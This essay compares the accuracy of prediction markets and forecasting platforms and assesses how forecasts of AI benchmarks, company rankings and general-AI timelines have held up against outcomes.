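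A fair comparison needs matched questions, and few exist. One set came from a bot that copied questions from Metaculus to Manifold. A Metaculus employee scored 64 of them over the periods while they were open on both sites, and Metaculus did better on 48. Its average Brier score was 0.084, against 0.107 for Manifold, or a typical miss of about 29 percentage points instead of 33. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions. The bot's operator chose the questions by personal interest, and many were about the war in Ukraine, so they count as fewer than 64 independent tests.

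Brier.fyi, the successor to Calibration City, has the broadest set of matched questions. In mid-2025, wasabipesto reported in *Calibration City* on 931 linked markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Kalshi led by a few percent, but no platform won on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket were good at sports, and Metaculus was best on scientific questions. The last result is perhaps the most relevant to AI, although questions about AI companies or regulation may have more in common with business and politics.

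The same report states that a month before closing, 62% of markets were within 30 points of the correct answer, "representing a Brier score of 0.09". A forecast that misses by exactly 30 points scores 0.3², or 0.09, so 62% of markets scored 0.09 or better. The 0.09 is easy to misread as the platforms' average score.

Platforms also publish assessments of themselves. Servan-Schreiber's assessment of Hypermind covers 1,141 of its markets and gives it a Brier score of 0.119. He compares this with 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets from Brier.fyi, which scored 0.165 and 0.199. He acknowledges that the questions differed, so he reweighted the Polymarket and Kalshi scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics. Polymarket's score improved to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151, which reversed their order. If reweighting five broad topics can reverse that order, the remaining differences between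 questions could easily account for Hypermind's lead. He concludes only that the three platforms are in the same range.

Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' predictions, compared them with Polymarket's on the same questions. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* scored both on 25 central bank meetings, each of which could end in a rate rise, a cut or no change. The superforecasters averaged 0.102 per meeting and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. The superforecasters were also ahead on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, but those forecasts cover only 25 decisions, and central banks often respond to the same economic news. The result supports using superforecasters on interest rates but is weaker evidence about other subjects.

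Studies of the 2024 election disagree about how the platforms rank. Clinton and Huang (2025) found in *Prediction Markets?* that 93% of PredictIt's political markets beat chance at predicting the outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But Polymarket offered many more odd questions, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Good Authority reports that once Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket were no longer significantly different, though PredictIt stayed ahead.

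Crane and Strumpf, who used data supplied by Kalshi, compared the platforms on the same contests and days and got nearly the opposite order. In the national race Polymarket scored 0.166, Kalshi 0.185 and PredictIt 0.219. Matching removes the problem of different questions, but the national race has only one outcome. Trump won, so the site that gave him the highest probability was bound to score well. Had Kamala Harris won with the same prices, PredictIt would have come first and Polymarket last. The seven battleground states don't add much, because Trump won all of them. In nine governor races Kalshi was slightly ahead of Polymarket, with 0.100 against 0.108.

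None of this justifies always trusting one site. Who makes the forecasts seems to matter more than how they are combined. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which compared markets with polls of forecasters, found that participants with strong records outperformed the rest by much more than either method outperformed the other, even though the weaker group was three times the size. A reader choosing between two matched forecasts should look first at who made them and how many took part, and then at each site's record on that topic.

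### Prices near 0 and 100%

Metaforecast's warning about extreme market prices follows from the same trading costs. Suppose a market price implies a 4% chance of a disaster within a year, and a trader is sure that the true figure is 1%. Buying "No" costs 96 cents and returns 99 cents on average, a gain of about 3%. If the trader can earn 4% elsewhere without risk, they have no reason to correct the price.

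Platform rules add to the distortion. Kalshi contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, so their prices can't represent a probability of one in a thousand. On PredictIt in 2020, fees and betting limits kept the prices of near-certain outcomes below $1. Crane and Strumpf cite work by Crane and Vinson showing that a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts could have profited there only on contracts for near-certain outcomes.

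Buyers may also overpay for unlikely outcomes. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found the favourite–longshot bias, also familiar from horse racing, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. So a market price of 3% and a Metaculus forecast of 0.5% may reflect the same view, and averaging them would include the market's bias in the result.

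The distortion can affect mid-range prices too. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) compared prices with outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket by topic and time left. For Kalshi contracts trading at 75 cents, the estimated chance of the event was about 89% in politics and 69% in weather. Political prices on both platforms were too close to 50%, as were Kalshi prices on most topics when the outcome was more than a month away. This suggests that when a distant political event is priced at 80%, its probability is somewhat higher. Le has no separate category for AI, so there is no equivalent correction for AI markets.

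### What the platforms reward

Sites without real-money trading avoid some of these problems, but their prizes and rankings can distort forecasts in other ways, as Sempere and another forecaster, Alex Lawsen, discussed in 2021. Suppose 100 people enter a contest with one question and one prize for the best score, and all of them believe the event has a 70% chance. If everyone says 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one person says 99% instead, they win outright if the event happens, so their chance of the prize rises to 70%. But their forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.21 for an honest one.

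Others may then copy the trick, or say 1% in the hope of being the only winner if the event doesn't happen. The median of their forecasts may be far from 70%. The incentive is weaker in a contest with many questions, where skill counts for more, and weaker still if prizes depend on each person's score rather than their rank. Hypermind, for instance, divides its prize money among its best traders in proportion to their profits.

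A contest also gives people a reason to withhold useful information, since a comment that improves a rival's forecast lowers their own chance of winning. The crowd forecast then leaves out things that some of its members know. Readers can check how a tournament awards its prizes and treat its forecasts with more caution if prizes go only to the top few forecasters.

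## How existing forecasts about AI have fared

### What a search turns up

Many AI markets are about which company will lead a ranking on a certain date. A company can have one of the strongest models and still have almost no chance of topping the ranking that settles the market. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that in mid-October 2026 Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the "best AI model" at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. OpenAI's low price suggests that the prices don't simply reflect each company's technical strength, as 吳 reads them. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra about a month earlier, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, as 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

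Kalshi has a market on which company's model will have the highest coding average on the LiveBench benchmark on 31 December 2026. In late August, Anthropic's contract traded at close to 60 cents, implying a probability of about 60%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, about two more than OpenAI's best model. But a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought a new OpenAI coding model was the most likely thing to change the outcome, so they may have paid more attention than the traders to what companies would release by December.

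The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract on Kalshi would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. One such company, Abacus.AI, was already fifth. If the panel was right, the nine prices should add up to about 90 cents, and scaling them up to $1 would overstate the chances of all nine companies.

Markets on company events can be thinly traded. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, with about $319,000 traded in total. That percentage was the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, which were nearly six cents apart. Buying "Yes" on all seven ranges would have cost more than $1.11, although at most one could pay out $1.

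Surveys are often more useful than markets for questions about the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question was about the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Task length is measured in hours of a human expert's work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

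### How useful the markets are

An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covered Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counted "some dozens" of AI markets with about $25 million in trading, compared with 2,821 markets and $3.8 billion on wars, epidemics, bank failures and other risks. Policy markets had $1.42 billion in trading, but nearly half of that was on a government shutdown, a possible nominee to chair the Federal Reserve and a TikTok ban.

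The Asterisk author judged the AI markets too low in quality to guide anyone's decisions. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets, for example, look only days ahead and settle based on rankings from Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Those votes measure which answers people like rather than how well a model does a job. The author doubted that a company choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation would learn much from these markets.

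The article's author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, and the article goes on to argue that people would rather ask a chatbot than search Polymarket. This calls for some caution about the article's verdict, though anyone can check the settlement rules. The LiveBench market avoids both of the article's objections, since it looked four months ahead in August and depends on task scores. It still wouldn't help much with choosing a model, because the winner may lead by a fraction of a point and cost far more than the runner-up. It also wouldn't show how fast AI is improving, since a ranking has a leader even if no model has improved.

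### When general AI will arrive

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is probably the best-known question, and Manifold's question of the same name copies its criteria. Manifold's *AGI When?* and Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) depend only on a Turing test. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and in an "adversarial" one they try as hard as they can to expose the machine. The table also includes the LEAP survey and a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, which the website Digg reported in November 2026.

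| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, late 2026 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and several other tests, including one of robotics | Median April 2030 |
| Manifold's copy, April 2026 | The same | Mean 2036 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | An AI passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Median May 2029 |
| Manifold's *AGI When?*, May 2026 | An AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test | Mean 2046 |
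| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

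The six-year gap between Metaculus and Manifold's copy may come from how the two sites summarize forecasts rather than from a disagreement. Metaculus shows a median and Manifold a mean, which is later than the median when some of the probability lies on very late dates. In February 2025, for example, the Metaculus median was April 2030, but the crowd put a quarter of its probability before late 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. Manifold's copy also had only 23 traders.

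The two Turing-test questions are much harder to reconcile. Traders on Manifold treat 2049 as "2049 or later", so a mean of 2046 implies at most about a 15% chance by the end of 2029. (If q is that chance, the mean can't be later than 2049 − 20q.) Metaculus put the chance at 50% by May 2029. The criteria are similar, so either the two crowds disagree or something is wrong with Manifold's market. An earlier comment there mentions a mean of 2031, and it's hard to think of any AI news that would justify a 15-year delay. Some traders doubted that anyone would hold such a test, or train an AI to lie well enough to pass it. Manifold still uses this market for the "Big Clock" on its AI page.

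The LEAP dates are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The median date on that condition is 2050, so the overall chance of general AI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Experts gave 75% for 2065 on the same condition, which suggests that the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

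Differences in question wording could explain much of the gap between LEAP and Metaculus. A system could pass a fixed set of tests that some people can pass but still be too expensive or worse than a top lawyer or architect. But LEAP's experts also disagree when they answer identical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

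The gap between Legg and the LEAP experts is probably a real disagreement. By the same arithmetic, the experts gave their version about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Anyone who accepted both forecasts would have to give at least a 45% chance (65% minus 20%) to Minimal AGI arriving before 2028 and LEAP's version taking more than another decade. That is possible, but people who expect Minimal AGI so soon rarely seem to expect such a long wait for LEAP's version.

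Questions that don't define AGI are worse. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of these questions from early 2025, had warned that a company might announce AGI as marketing, so a market that settles on an announcement may overstate the chance of AGI itself.

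### Forecasts that were too slow

Nobody can score the forecasts of general AI yet, but many shorter-term forecasts have resolved. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind to forecast AI benchmark scores, and later rounds also ran on Metaculus. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that forecasters expected a best score of about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but the actual best score was about 50%. AI improved more slowly than they expected at resisting deliberately altered images.

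In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made and debated forecasts for four months, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

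The broadest recent review is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd writes about AI and is a LEAP panellist. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

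| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
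| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The revenue error was much smaller than the FrontierMath error. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics sooner than almost all forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that the median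 LEAP expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, counting cases where AI only gave substantial help. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year, so the experts' forecast implied a low but not negligible chance of a solution within a year or so.

Todd's ranking of the groups may already be out of date. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected general AI three years earlier than experts did. They also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' date.

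### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

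The Metaculus crowd has predicted an AI milestone too early at least once. When a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus's median date for "weakly general" AI was 18 October 2025. That date came from Anthony's Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which was still open at the end of October 2025. By then the median had moved to October 2027. Passing a median date is only weak evidence of an error, since the crowd gave an even chance to a later date. The question's criteria may also have caused some of the delay. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI because a single system would have to pass every test, including the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

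AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges prominent people's forecasts more harshly than Todd does. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two verdicts are partly compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but only slightly too optimistic by Todd's standard. The ledger also chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average.

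Selection also affects Metaculus's record. Its own 2023 review found that its AI forecasts did better than chance, but a review can score only resolved questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier outside review, mentions a question writer who promised to resolve up to 40 overdue AI questions within weeks. Eighteen months later, this still hadn't happened. Overdue questions could easily differ from resolved ones, for instance if clear successes are easier to settle than failures or borderline cases.

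### Whether to expect faster progress than forecasters do

The best argument for shifting every crowd forecast about AI towards faster progress is that different groups have underestimated progress on different measures since at least 2021. Todd offers a plausible explanation for this. When a benchmark is new, a rise in scores from 2% to 4% looks small, but it is a doubling, and two more doublings bring the score to 16%. Someone who expects two more points each time will predict 8%.

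But the misses are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent misses would be, because many had the same cause. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were all too slow when the new trend continued. If the errors in ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, the forecasts reveal about as much about forecasters' usual bias as 1.4 independent forecasts would (10/(1 + 9 × 0.7)).

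Forecasters have also begun to correct themselves. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after 2025, and between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. A full correction to a recent forecast would therefore be too large, because the forecast already reflects some of the same news. The METR forecasts suggest that some correction is still needed, since by early May AI had nearly reached the level forecast for December. Older forecasts need a larger correction, though Metaculus or LEAP may have newer ones.

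The same correction can't simply be applied to different kinds of questions. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they were at 94% about a year after the forecast, which is at least four times as fast. If LEAP's 24 years to general AI also shrank by a factor of four, the median would move from 2050 to 2032. If progress instead ran at 75% of the forecast pace, as it did for *AI 2027*, the median would move to 2058. Neither calculation is sensible, because a benchmark can go from hard to solved in a year, while LEAP's definition covers every office job, at a reasonable cost. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

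A modest upward correction makes sense for forecasts of benchmark scores and other technical abilities over the next year or two. Raising a 30% chance to 40% seems defensible, but raising it to 80% would need specific evidence about the benchmark. Dates predicted by company leaders need to be moved later. Past underestimates of progress don't help with forecasting which company will lead a ranking or what Anthropic will be worth, even when a market exists on those questions.

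Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't yet be corrected for past error, because the arrival date is unknown. The Metaculus median was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October and April 2030 again in late 2026. Someone who had adjusted the February forecast towards faster progress would have seen the median move about three years in the opposite direction by October, and still couldn't tell whether the adjustment was a mistake.
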